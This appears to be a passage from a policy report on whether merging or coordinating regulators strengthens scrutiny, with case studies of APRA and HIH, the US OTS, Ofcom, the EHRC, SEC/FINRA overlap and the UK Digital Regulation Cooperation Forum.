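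John Laker, who sat on APRA's first board and later ran the organisation, told Padula that young supervisors had faced "hardened and crusty old general insurers". Industry groups wanted the merger to make supervision cheaper, and called the expected saving the "Wallis dividend", after the inquiry that had proposed the merger. Some staff would have left anyway, but probably not so many within three years if their jobs had stayed in Canberra and nobody had been looking for savings.

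The loss mattered because the law on general insurers dated from 1973 and relied on numbers the insurers supplied. An insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by the greatest of A$2 million, 20% of its annual premiums and 15% of its provision for outstanding claims. The provision is the insurer's own estimate of what it will have to pay.

Suppose an insurer collects A$500 million a year in premiums, has assets of A$930 million and will eventually have to pay A$1,000 million in claims, so it is insolvent. If it estimates the claims at A$800 million, it appears to have A$130 million to spare, which is more than the A$120 million the law requires. The low estimate makes the accounts look better and also reduces the safety margin the insurer must hold. A supervisor who can only check the arithmetic will pass this insurer, but one who has spent years looking at claims for injured workers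 might ask why the estimate is so low.

### What APRA knew about HIH

HIH, Australia's second-largest general insurer, went into liquidation in March 2001 with debts of A$5.3 billion. The royal commission blamed the collapse mainly on HIH's failure to provide properly for future claims, according to the Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003).

APRA had warnings for about a year. Early in 2000 it learned that HIH was buying a lot of reinsurance, possibly to smooth its reported profits, and many of these deals turned out to be disguised loans. By the middle of the year HIH had written off A$400 million in assets of FAI, an insurer it had bought without checking the books, and newspapers had begun to criticise it. An anonymous former employee sent APRA a worrying report on the company. APRA began detailed inquiries in August. In October the manager responsible met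 HIH and told APRA's board that the company would still satisfy the solvency rules. Board members who raised what they had heard in the market got reassuring answers.

Westpac, HIH's bank, was less easily reassured, and in October it had HIH commission an audit from Ernst & Young, which found the company's finances "delicately poised". The responsible manager at APRA received the report in December and, as Padula recounts, skimmed its summary before leaving on a scheduled trip abroad. HIH then failed to send APRA its figures for the last quarter of 2000, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*. On 1 March 2001 APRA asked HIH to explain why the regulator should not appoint an inspector, and two weeks later HIH was in liquidation.

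Insurance Times reported that counsel to the royal commission counted at least 17 opportunities that APRA missed in two years. Counsel was arguing a case against APRA, and the commissioner's finding was more balanced. He concluded that APRA's failure to act did not contribute to the collapse, but that its work "fell short of that which the community was entitled to expect". HIH had also misled APRA, according to Karp, and APRA had no legal right to private information about the group's foreign companies.

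APRA had ordered its own review from John Palmer, a former head of Canada's financial supervisor. Palmer thought APRA had lacked good staff and sufficient enforcement powers in the three years before the collapse, according to Insurance News' *APRA acknowledges Palmer report criticisms*. He also criticised a method APRA had introduced in 2000 for supervising large firms. The method assumed that these firms were sophisticated and well run, which made it difficult for supervisors to recognise one that wasn't. It also included no guidance on the early signs of trouble or on when supervisors should alert their superiors.

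That assumption predated APRA. Laker recalled that at the Reserve Bank, "one raised eyebrow" was usually enough to make a bank comply. He thought this had worked because the rules for banks were strong, while those for general insurance were "back in the Dark Ages". Karp said that supervisors at the insurance commission mostly left companies alone if they met the basic requirements. APRA therefore inherited a gentle approach from both of its main predecessors, but strong rules only from the Reserve Bank.

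The old specialist commission might well have missed HIH's problems too. It had approved HIH's purchase of another insurer in 1995 despite misgivings in the reports on the deal. Courts and ministers had overruled some of its attempts to act against companies, and Karp thought this had made supervisors hesitant to use their powers. APRA's board believed that its only effective power over a troubled insurer was to appoint an inspector, which would frighten investors away and perhaps cause the company to collapse. Laker called this the "thermonuclear option". The merger probably made APRA less likely to understand what it saw at HIH, but a supervisor that understood more might still have hesitated to act.

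### Recovery without a demerger

The royal commission recommended keeping APRA as a single prudential supervisor, and the government agreed. In 2003 three full-time executives replaced its part-time board. That year's budget gave APRA A$21.9 million more over four years to hire technical experts and to attract and keep front-line supervisors (Peter Costello's *Strengthening Prudential Regulation* (2003)). By August 2004 APRA had about 508 staff and funding for about 570.

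APRA also changed what it expected of its supervisors. In their 2004 account, its new leaders say integration is more about teams with the right mix of skills than about individuals who can supervise every industry. A new rating system set out how much supervisors should intervene as a firm's condition worsened. By then Parliament had replaced much of the outdated insurance law, and APRA had wider powers to set standards for insurers, according to its *Answers to Questions on Notice*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lessons From HIH Collapse Helped Australia's Insurers* reports that APRA later began to treat an insurance group as one economic unit. This change addressed Karp's complaint that his powers had stopped at each licensed company.

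APRA changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much difference the extra specialists made. But it stayed merged throughout, which suggests that it could have kept its insurance specialists in the first place, working in mixed teams, if it had been under less pressure to save money.

In its next test, APRA found the fault but did not get it corrected soon enough. On a routine visit in August 2002, it found weaknesses in risk controls at National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest, and warned the bank's board. When supervisors returned a year later, managers still seemed slow to act. In January 2004 the bank disclosed large losses from unauthorised currency trading.

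### When the stricter supervisor takes over

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, also called thrifts, which mainly made home loans. It was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and some banks could choose between it and another supervisor. Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved to the OTS in 2007. In May 2008 an OTS official let IndyMac, a savings bank that failed that July, record $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March, which made the bank look better capitalised than it had been.

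Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011 most of its banks moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which already supervised national banks, while some state-chartered thrifts went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2017), João Granja and Christian Leuz used this change to study the effects of strict supervision. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published a later version in 2024.

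Strict supervision is usually hard to study because supervisors are strictest with banks that are already in trouble. If lending falls after a tough inspection, the inspection may have caused the fall, or the bank's problems may have caused both. When the OTS closed, a large group of banks got a new supervisor at once, regardless of their condition. The two economists could compare these banks with others before and after the change.

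Supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter, and their lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10% relative to other banks. A strict supervisor might be expected to reduce lending, by making banks admit to bad loans and hold on to their capital. Because the increase is relative, the former OTS banks' lending need not have grown rapidly, or at all. If other banks' lending fell from 100 to 90, for example, a former OTS bank whose lending fell only to 99 would be 10% ahead.

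The increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks that the new regime affected more. This makes sense if strict supervision both forces banks to recognise losses and improves how they are managed. Suppose two banks each need 8 million of capital, and a new supervisor makes each recognise a loss of 2 million. The bank that starts with 9 million has to shrink or raise money, while the one that starts with 12 million can keep lending. If the supervisor also makes both banks improve how they choose and manage loans, only the second can use the improvement straight away. Granja and Leuz concluded that supervision can correct weaknesses in management as well as in capital.

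Savings banks may also have been moving away from mortgages after the housing crash, whoever supervised them. Granja and Leuz tested this and found that it couldn't explain the whole increase. Their comparison still depends on the two groups of banks otherwise following similar paths, and lending is only an indirect sign of how well inspectors do their work. But unlike the inquiries into HIH and RBS, the study has a large group of banks that changed supervisor, a comparison group, and separate evidence that scrutiny had changed.

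Several features of this merger favoured stronger scrutiny. The OCC already supervised banks, so its staff didn't have to learn a new industry, and it was the stricter and larger partner, so its standards were likely to prevail. The merger also meant that banks could no longer switch to the OTS, an option that could encourage the "competition in laxity" that Barth and colleagues suspected where banks have several supervisors. On the same day in July 2011, a new consumer bureau took over much of the consumer protection work for the largest banks, which left the OCC with fewer competing duties. If Congress had instead merged the OCC into the OTS and kept the OTS's managers, the organisation chart would have looked much the same, but scrutiny might have weakened.

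The OTS also had a narrow mandate and specialist staff, which critics of mergers want to protect, but these qualities didn't make it vigilant. A specialist supervisor that oversees few kinds of firm can come to depend on those firms, which is one way regulators are captured.

### The payments regulator's turn

Britain has since planned another merger of financial regulators. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and move most of its work into the FCA. The regulator, which opened in 2015, oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. Ministers said that payment firms had to spend time and money dealing with three regulators, and that this was hardest on small firms. The transfer needs an act of Parliament, and the Payment Systems Regulator keeps its powers until it takes effect.

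Merging the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA would be a smaller step than creating the FSA was. The regulator has its own board and legal powers, but it has always been a subsidiary of the FCA, so its staff would not have to move to another city or learn a new field. The greater risk is that payments would get less attention, because the regulator's board discusses little else, while the FCA's board also deals with matters ranging from insurance sales to stock market abuse. Counting agenda items before the transfer and again three years later, as the RBS report did in its own count, would be a simple way to check whether this had happened.

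### Which cause was at work?

Staff losses, shifts of attention and inherited standards show up differently in a supervisor's records. When specialists have left, inspectors look at the evidence but don't understand it, as happened when APRA accepted in October 2000 that HIH was solvent. When attention has moved elsewhere, nobody looks, as at the FSA, where the dangers at RBS hardly appear in the board's minutes. When the inherited standards are too lenient, supervisors see the problem but leave it to the firm, as the FSA did with RBS's commercial lending.

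How far the merger was to blame varies by case. APRA's merger probably caused much of its loss of staff, through the move to Sydney and the promised savings, but another merger could avoid both. A merger is likely to shift attention only if the combined duties compete for it, as conduct and prudential work did at the FSA. Mergers mainly spread standards that one partner already had. The Reserve Bank's trusting approach did harm when APRA applied it to insurers, but the OCC's strictness seems to have improved savings banks.

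Recovery also takes different lengths of time. More than three years after HIH collapsed, APRA still had fewer staff than its predecessors. The FSA's board turned its attention to the banks within weeks, and in September 2007 it discussed their shortage of funding in detail. But in late October, about six weeks after the run on Northern Rock, the FSA's supervisors sent RBS a letter listing 16 problems to deal with, compared with 42 in 2005. They told RBS that it had earned a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision as a reward for cooperating and having good controls.

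## What does a merger cost, and what happens to the budget afterwards?

Insurers expected APRA to cost less than the bodies it replaced, and the pressure to save money helped drive out people who understood insurance. But savings from a merger can also pay for more inspectors. The outcome depends on how much the merger costs, how much it cuts overheads, and what the government then does with the budget.

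### Two bodies with £4 million each

Suppose two oversight bodies each get £4 million a year and spend £1 million of it on overheads, such as a chief executive, an office, a payroll system and an annual report. Together they have £6 million left for scrutiny. If they merge, the new body needs only one of each, though each costs slightly more, so its overheads are £1.5 million. The ministry may then hold the combined budget at £8 million or cut it by 10%.

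| £ million a year | Separate | Merged | Separate, 10% cut | Merged, 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Overheads | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Left for scrutiny | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The merger added £0.5 million and the budget cut took away £0.8 million, so the fall from £6 million before the merger to £5.7 million afterwards does not show that merging weakened scrutiny. A cut of just over 6% is enough to cancel the merger's saving. The two decisions may still be connected, since a minister who has promised that a merger will save money has a ready reason to cut the budget.

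The merger also has a transition cost, which includes new computer systems, rent on empty offices and redundancy payments. If that comes to £1 million, the saving of £0.5 million a year will take two years to cover it. If the ministry provides no extra money, the merged body will have only £5.5 million for scrutiny in its first year, less than the separate bodies had.

Equalising pay can cost more than it first appears to, because the increase is permanent. If one body pays its 40 staff £5,000 a year less than the other, matching the higher rate costs £0.2 million a year. That reduces the annual saving from £0.5 million to £0.3 million, so the transition costs take more than three years to recover.

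A merged budget can also hide a cut to one duty. Each of the separate bodies spent £3 million on scrutiny. If the merged body's head spends £4.5 million on scrutiny for one duty and £2 million for the other, total scrutiny spending rises by 8%, but spending on the second duty falls by a third. Parliament sees the same £8 million budget however the head divides the scrutiny money.

### What it cost to create Ofcom

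Ofcom replaced five regulators on 29 December 2003. Telecoms, television and radio were converging, and some firms had to deal with several regulators. In 2002–03 the five spent about £118 million and employed 1,062 people, more than half of them at the agency that managed the radio spectrum.

The government estimated that planning and designing the merger of five regulators into Ofcom would cost £5 million, and listed other costs without estimating them. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) put the cost of the merger at £79.3 million, about two thirds of what the five regulators spent in a year.

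| Cost of the merger | £ million |
|---|---|
| Empty buildings | 18.5 |
| Capital spending | 15.5 |
| Redundancy, early retirement and closure | 13.1 |
| Professional fees | 12.6 |
| Other staff costs | 8.9 |
| Interest on the government's loan | 4.5 |
| Everything else | 6.2 |
| **Total** | **79.3** |

Empty buildings were the largest cost because Ofcom inherited 45 properties and wanted a single new headquarters. The auditors assumed that Ofcom would earn no further rent from the empty buildings, so the final bill may have been lower than they estimated. But they couldn't price the time staff spent winding up their old employers instead of regulating.

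The Department of Trade and Industry lent Ofcom £52.3 million, and the firms that Ofcom licensed were to repay it with interest through higher fees. Ofcom paid for the empty buildings out of its ordinary budget, which left less money for its regulatory work.

In 2004–05, its first full financial year, Ofcom spent £122 million. The auditors estimated that the five regulators would have spent £139 million, which implies a saving of £17 million. The implied saving was £13 million the next year and, based on Ofcom's forecast, £16 million the year after. At that rate the merger would repay its cost in a little over five years.

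Most of the saving, however, comes from adjustments. The baseline, the five regulators' final annual costs, was £125 million, only £3 million more than Ofcom spent. The auditors added about £14 million for inflation, new duties and VAT, which Ofcom had to pay but three of its predecessors could reclaim. These adjustments are reasonable in principle, but the other two predecessors had also paid VAT. Nobody could establish how much, so the auditors counted Ofcom's whole £8 million VAT bill as a new cost, which makes the saving look somewhat too large. VAT goes back to the Treasury, so taxpayers don't lose by it, but Ofcom couldn't spend it on scrutiny.

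The regulators that merged into Ofcom had 1,152 staff at the handover, and Ofcom budgeted for 822 in 2004–05. Staff costs fell by only about 8%, because Ofcom chose to employ fewer, better-paid people and to do more policy work and less operational work. Whether this helped scrutiny depends on how many of the lost posts belonged to people who looked for breaches. Firms generally thought Ofcom more capable than its predecessors, and many credited the merger with Ofcom's decision to open BT's local lines to competitors. Parliament had given Ofcom new powers at the same time, so the merger may not be the only reason.

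Some savings needed further investment. The old regulators ran 70 computer systems, and Ofcom kept 45 of them at its launch. Annual IT costs still fell from over £26 million to around £20 million. Ofcom then planned to spend about £15 million more over two years, and expected this to cut IT costs to less than half their old level by 2008–09.

The timetable also cost money. Ministers announced the merger in December 2000, but Ofcom had no chair until July 2002 and no chief executive until January 2003. Meanwhile, consultants charged about £4.5 million for a plan so detailed that it included job specifications. The new chief executive had his own ideas and revisited much of it. He also postponed the opening from July to December 2003 because the original date left too little time. The auditors advised governments planning other mergers to appoint leaders early, set a separate budget for the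 merger, and examine the old bodies' finances before combining them.

The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010) reports that the auditors found Ofcom was spending 27% less than its predecessors had. The merger had probably made regulation cheaper, but seven years on the auditors still couldn't assess whether Ofcom was meeting its objectives, because it didn't publish how it measured success.

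### The bill for 51 reorganisations

Ofcom was an unusually large merger. The National Audit Office estimated in 2010 that 51 central government reorganisations between 2005 and 2009 cost £780 million, or about £15 million each. The more complex mergers typically cost over £25 million. Staff costs made up 41% of the total, including 17% for redundancy and 12% for raising some salaries to match others. IT took about a fifth and property about 15%.

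The £780 million doesn't deduct any savings. Respondents reported £550 million of it, and the auditors used a model to estimate the rest, which covered costs that other respondents had mentioned but not priced. The auditors thought the total was too low, partly because it left out the work that didn't get done while new organisations were settling in. A quarter of the arm's-length bodies said the change had damaged productivity at first, and half said it had damaged morale.

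Nearly all the arm's-length bodies that answered the question said the benefits already exceeded the costs or eventually would. That is a little hard to believe, because only 43% had a budget for the change when ministers announced it. The Treasury also gave no extra money for reorganisations, so organisations had to pay for them from their existing budgets, as in the bad first year of the £8 million example.

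The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) studied ministries, which are usually much bigger than oversight bodies. It found that a wholly new department cost at least £15 million in extra staff and buildings in its first year. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost almost £175 million, nearly all of it because of differences in pay. New departments took at least two years to settle and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. The institute later estimated that lost productivity could add another £19 million (Johnstone, *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, 2019).

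A small merger would cost far less than these averages, though the types of expense are the same. Officials tend to underestimate these costs. *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO* (Johnstone, 2012) reports that when the coalition government set out to close 262 public bodies, the Cabinet Office expected transition costs of £425 million, but the National Audit Office (NAO) thought they could reach £830 million. Even so, the NAO's *Reorganising central government bodies* judged that departments were on course to deliver the promised cost reductions.

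Ministers can also overlook the cost of new duties. IPCO took on eight new duties without extra money. The Home Office's lower estimate for the planned biometrics watchdog, £2.2 million a year, is just the cost of the existing offices.

### From £70 million to £17 million

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, shows what can happen to a merged body's budget over a decade. In October 2007 it replaced separate commissions for sex equality, race and disability, and also became responsible for age, religion, sexual orientation and human rights.

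The EHRC started with £70 million a year, more than the £50.4 million its predecessors had spent between them, according to Public Services International, a trade union federation. Public Finance's *Phillips takes philosophical approach to CEHRs budget* (2007) reported that one of the old commissions had argued for £125 million. Trevor Phillips, who chaired the new body, replied that nobody would want the merger "if we weren't going to enjoy some economies of scale".

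Setting up the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) cost nearly £39 million, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on Equality and Human Rights Commission published* (2010) called the process "patently flawed". The commissions it replaced had offered all their staff early severance or retirement, and the EHRC had little say in who took it. The National Audit Office found that 185 people left, receiving £11 million in total. Another 347 transferred, according to the EHRC. The new body opened with 140 posts unfilled and only 10 of its 25 directors in place. It then hired back seven of the leavers as consultants for £0.3 million, after they had received £0.6 million to leave.

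The table below combines figures from the National Audit Office's *Briefing for the Women and Equalities Committee* (2017) with figures that a minister, Jo Johnson, gave to MPs, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2017). None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | £63.6 million spent | – |
| 2010–11 | £48 million spent | 465 |
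| 2015–16 | £20.3 million spent | 203 |
| Plans announced in 2017 | £17.4 million budget for 2019–20 | 179 posts |

Johnson gave several reasons for the cuts. The government was trying to reduce a large deficit. The EHRC had started with too much money and repeatedly failed to spend it. Auditors had qualified its first three sets of accounts, meaning they couldn't fully approve them. It had also lost its grants programme, telephone helpline and some conciliation work, which together cost £10.1 million.

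The lost functions account for less than a quarter of the £43.3 million fall in spending between 2008–09 and 2015–16. The generous initial budget accounts for some of the rest, but spending in 2015–16 was still 60% below the £50.4 million that the old commissions spent. If about £10 million of that £50.4 million went on the functions that were later lost, spending on everything else halved, from about £40 million to £20 million, while the number of duties grew.

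Most of the cuts came from a decision about funding, and separate commissions would have faced the same Treasury. But the merger probably made the cuts easier to justify. The rushed launch left the EHRC short of managers, which can't have helped it to spend its budget or control its grants. Ministers later cited its failure to do either. The EHRC might have lost less money if the merger had been better run.

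Onora O'Neill, then chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), defended the merged body before the Select Committee on the Equality Act 2010 and Disability (2015). The old disability commission had 205 staff and £21 million when it closed, while the EHRC had £17 million of core funding for all its duties. But O'Neill said the disability commission would have had only £5 million if the government had cut its budget as deeply as the EHRC's.

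Her figure is about right if the cut is measured from the EHRC's £70 million budget. If it is measured from the £50.4 million that the three commissions spent, a proportional cut to £17 million would have left the disability commission with about £7 million. Both calculations assume that ministers would have cut all three commissions by the same proportion. Disabled people's organisations might have defended a commission of their own more successfully, or ministers might have closed it.

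### How much goes on disability?

A member of the same committee asked what percentage of the EHRC's time went on disabled people. The witnesses answered with legal cases, saying that disability featured in 19 of the previous year's 41. O'Neill described this as "the majority of our attention", although it is 46%. Cases also differ greatly in cost, and she said the most expensive recent ones had concerned disability.

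The EHRC's chief legal officer explained that much of its work covered several groups at once. For example, a court ruling about planning applications from Gypsies and Travellers had clarified a duty that also protects disabled people. This overlap is an advantage of the merger, but it makes any division of the budget by group partly arbitrary. The published figures were not divided by group at all. The accounts for 2015–16 divided spending into staff, running costs, delivery and depreciation. The business plan for the following year allocated money to aims such as "significant impact" (£5.5 million) and "improved capability" (£4.7 million). Nobody could tell from either document whether disability now received £2 million or £8 million.

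Many disabled people thought they had lost out. Parallel Parliament's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2018) records a 2018 debate in which a member of the committee recalled witnesses who believed the merger had diluted the focus on disability. The witnesses also regretted the loss of a separate disability discrimination law, which Parliament had replaced in 2010, so their complaint wasn't only about the merger.

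Formal inquiries would be a more direct measure of scrutiny, but there were few. The Equality and Human Rights Commission launched two in its first six months, on social housing and human rights. In 2015–16, with about a third of the money it had spent in 2008–09, it carried out one, on recruitment to boards, and had one investigation under way. That year it also worked informally with 25 employers and service providers to improve their practices. These numbers are too small to show much about the effect of the cuts, and they can't be used to judge the merger without matching counts from the three old commissions.

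The loss of the helpline shows more clearly how a cut can weaken scrutiny. About 70 staff had answered calls from the public, and the EHRC used the calls to learn where discrimination was happening and which cases it might take to court. In 2012 the government gave the service to a contractor. According to the National Audit Office, the contractor referred 445 cases in 2014 and 2015. The EHRC thought 52 of them had strategic value and took none to court. Some may have been weak cases, but the EHRC also complained that the contractor's data were poor.

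Ministers also kept some control over how the EHRC spent its remaining money. Its £21 million settlement included £4.5 million for discretionary programmes, and spending above £750,000 needed a minister's approval. Responsibility for the EHRC moved between departments three times from 2007 to 2015, which delayed decisions about its funding and made it harder to hire permanent staff. *Vital institutions 01* (Ali and Pegram, 2026) calls for budgets that cover several years. That would help the EHRC to plan, but disabled people would still need a separate figure in the accounts to see what they were getting.

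## Can separate bodies with overlapping duties do as well by cooperating?

Setting up the merged equality commission cost nearly £39 million, whereas two bodies can sign an agreement to work together for almost nothing and cancel it if it fails. They won't get every benefit of a merger, and which benefits they get depends on how they cooperate.

### Five ways to cooperate

An information-sharing agreement lets each body see some of what the other has collected. The invented country's two inspectors could use one to connect the journalist's phone record with the drone flight over the same street. They could then combine different kinds of evidence as a merged body would, as far as the law allows the exchange. But sharing a record doesn't oblige anyone to investigate it, so both inspectors could know about the journalist and each leave the matter to the other.

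In a joint inspection, both teams visit a police force at the same time. Officers answer questions once instead of twice, and specialists in both fields look at the same files. But inspectors who compare notes throughout the visit tend to miss the same faults, which makes the second check less valuable. Each inspector still writes her own report, so the force may get contradictory advice.

The bodies can also agree which of them will lead on each subject they share. This gives the police a first point of contact and stops each inspector waiting for the other to act. In Britain the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the principal competition authority, but regulators of industries such as aviation and telecoms can also apply competition law, as the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) explains. Those powers come from statute, and an informal agreement can't create powers.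 If the law gives neither inspector authority over drones that track phones, naming the Drone Inspector as lead won't let her demand the records.

If they shared technical staff, the two inspectors could employ the radio engineer whom neither could afford alone. They would gain some of a merger's economies of scale, but the engineer would have two bosses with different priorities. Canada's information and privacy commissioners had some trouble of this kind when they shared administrative staff.

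A standing forum has regular meetings, a small staff and a programme of joint work. It helps member bodies study new technology that will concern several of them and agree what to tell the public about it. It usually can't settle a dispute between members who refuse to compromise.

Under these arrangements, no single head can move ten inspectors from phones to drones when drones become more dangerous, but nor can one take them off drones to clear a backlog of phone requests. Parliament can still see two budgets, and a minister who wants less scrutiny still has to influence two people.

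### Two overseers of American takeovers

When separate bodies cooperate, their duties still overlap, so the value of cooperation depends partly on whether a second overseer adds anything. American takeovers are one test of this. The board of a target company usually pays an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a judgment of whether the price is fair. The bank often earns much more if the deal goes through, so shareholders need to know about its conflicts of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees the companies that publish this information. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, oversees the banks that supply it.

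*How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* (Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2025) uses a difference in the disclosure rules for takeovers. The SEC had long required companies to disclose banks' conflicts of interest when shareholders voted on a takeover, but not in a tender offer, where the bidder buys shares directly from shareholders. In late 2007, FINRA began requiring banks to tell their clients about conflicts in both kinds of deal.

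| Type of deal | Before FINRA's rule | After FINRA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offer | Neither | FINRA only |
| Takeover with a shareholder vote | SEC only | Both |

The researchers and their assistants read the disclosures in 549 deals from 2000 to 2015 and scored each out of six. They gave up to three points for detail about fees that depended on the deal and up to three for detail about the bank's other ties to the companies. For example, a company would get one point for ties if it disclosed only what kind of work the bank had done for it before, and three if it also disclosed the past fees and any plans for future work. The study reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the table shows them in points.

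| Comparison | Difference in points out of six |
|---|---|
| SEC only, compared with neither | +0.9 |
| FINRA only, compared with neither | +2.9 |
| Both, compared with SEC only | +1.8 |
| Both, compared with FINRA only | −0.3 |

Oversight by either the SEC or FINRA alone was associated with better disclosure. Disclosure was also better when FINRA oversaw a deal alongside the SEC than when the SEC did so alone, probably because banks know most about their own conflicts and FINRA oversees banks. But disclosure was no better in deals that both oversaw than in deals that only FINRA oversaw. The estimated difference was slightly negative but only weakly significant, so it is safer to treat it as no gain than as harm.

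Berger and colleagues think FINRA checks less carefully when it expects the SEC to catch mistakes, much as the theory of duplicate checks predicts. The timing gives this some support, because the negative difference was statistically significant only in months when the SEC was not unusually busy and FINRA would have had the most reason to rely on it.

FINRA's requirement and its oversight began together, so the comparisons measure the combined effect of the rule and the overseer. The same paper cites a review that found no public FINRA sanction against an investment banker over takeover work between January 2008 and June 2013. FINRA may have corrected banks in private, or the banks may have followed the new rule. The figures for FINRA alone also depend on tender offers, which made up only about a fifth of the sample.

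An undated and apparently earlier draft of *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* found the opposite, that FINRA's arrival made disclosure worse in deals the SEC already oversaw. That draft scored how clearly companies said whether a conflict existed, whereas the 2025 version left out deals in which the researchers couldn't identify a conflict. Because the result reversed between versions with different samples and scoring, it is not a firm basis for designing regulators.

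In both versions, the overseers achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone. In the 2025 figures, the separate effects add up to 3.8 points, while the estimates for the pair imply a gain of about 2.6 or 2.7. That is still a large improvement on having no overseer, but FINRA alone would provide most of it. Neither version can show how a merged SEC and FINRA would have done, since no such body existed.

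### Taking turns

Overlapping bodies can also alternate. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in their 2014 paper *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the ratings that the two gave the same banks, and found that federal examiners were stricter. The turns followed a set timetable, so the difference can't be due to federal examiners getting weaker banks.

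Rotation costs less than having both supervisors examine a bank every time, and it comes close to the independent re-check that most oversight bodies lack. If the Drone Inspector finds faults in 15% of a force's flights one year and a colleague from another office finds them in 5% the next, somebody should ask why. One difference proves little, but a consistent gap across forty forces would suggest that one office is too lenient.

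Rotation reveals leniency but doesn't correct it. A bank that gets a poor rating from one supervisor may get a better one from the other before it has fixed much. Congress dealt with its lenient savings bank supervisor by closing it, but an agreement between a state body and a federal one gives neither the power to make the other stricter.

### What overlap costs the firms

Overlap also burdens companies. Iftekhar Hasan and three colleagues measured how widely the regulation of American firms was divided among federal agencies, and summarised their results in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A firm whose regulation was one standard deviation more fragmented was about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. Firms with more fragmented oversight also had higher operating costs, and analysts disagreed more about their future earnings,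 which suggests that buyers found them harder to value.

The drop in takeovers may not be entirely a loss. When somebody did buy one of these firms, its share price reacted more favourably than other targets' share prices did. Hasan and his colleagues think the extra trouble puts off buyers with only a weak reason to buy.

To test whether fragmentation caused the difference, they looked at the period after Donald Trump took office in 2017, when fragmentation fell sharply. The firms that fragmentation had affected most then became more likely to be targets, relative to other firms. But the new administration had promised general deregulation, so these firms may also have benefited from lighter rules.

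The study does not address whether several agencies find more faults than one, so it covers the drawbacks of overlap but not this possible benefit. It recommends coordinating the agencies' mandates rather than removing protections. That would help with contradictory demands, which the study describes as the main problem, but a firm would still answer to several agencies.

### Four British regulators and a forum

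A single web page can concern four British regulators. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, gives the example of a news site that asks visitors to accept tracking. The data protection regulator oversees such requests. The CMA also has an interest if a dominant platform designs the request to steer data away from rivals. Scam advertisements on the page can fall to Ofcom, and advertisements for unregulated investments to the FCA, which supervises financial conduct.

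The four coordinate such work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, Ofcom and the ICO (now the Information Commission) set it up in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. The members fund it equally. It had a core team of 16 in 2024–25, and the Institute for Government counted around 20 full-time staff in May 2026, according to Rijo. The forum is voluntary and, according to DRCF guidance, can't direct its members, who remain individually accountable.

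Much of the DRCF's work concerns AI. Its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a survey of 4,000 consumers about generative AI and another of 750 organisations that develop or use it. The forum estimates that joint AI research "likely saved each regulator £200k", or £800,000 in all. Supporters of mergers promise this kind of saving, and the regulators got it without merging. The estimate assumes that all four would otherwise have paid for similar research, which seems a little generous.

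The forum also ran a one-year pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave 17 organisations free informal advice from all four regulators at once. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the forum's own review found such a service could offer significant value to companies and regulators. But the pilot was set up to help companies follow the rules, which is different from checking whether they had.

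More recently the members have turned to personal AI agents, which can carry out tasks for users. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the four regulators sent ministers a joint letter about what they expect of firms that sell them, according to the DRCF (2026). The letter shows that a forum can produce a common position on a new technology, but whether scrutiny improves depends on what each regulator does when a firm ignores that position.

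Counting the investigations that one member opened because of another's evidence, and how many of them led to a correction, would be a better test than counting publications. The forum could also publish the disputes it failed to resolve. This information would show how close its members come to working as one body.

### Should the forum be able to give orders?

In 2019, before the forum existed, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee counted at least thirteen bodies with some responsibility for the online world and found gaps between their mandates. It proposed a Digital Authority that could instruct regulators to deal with particular problems. The regulators later replied that the forum could deliver some of the same benefits, while a new authority would add another layer of coordination and compete for scarce staff.

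The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) called the forum "a small step in the right direction" but recommended that Parliament turn it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board. The board would have an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members, and the members would be legally required to consult one another. The committee also complained that some regulators with relevant expertise were not members of the forum.

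The government rejected such a board in March 2022, arguing that it could "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability" and that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' aims (House of Lords Library, 2022). Google's plans for advertising in its web browser illustrate such a conflict, because limiting how advertisers track people can protect privacy while making it harder for Google's rivals to compete. If a board told the ICO to give way to the CMA in such a case, it would be unclear whom to blame for the lost privacy.

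That objection is fair when applied to giving a board the final word, but weaker when applied to the committee's proposed duties to consult and share information. In April 2021 the CMA, ICO and Ofcom had themselves acknowledged that a voluntary approach might have limits, and had suggested duties of this kind. Such duties would make cooperation depend less on whether the current chief executives get on. But each regulator would still be free to refuse, so the duties wouldn't resolve a real conflict of aims. A merged regulator could resolve such a conflict, though its head might do so in private.

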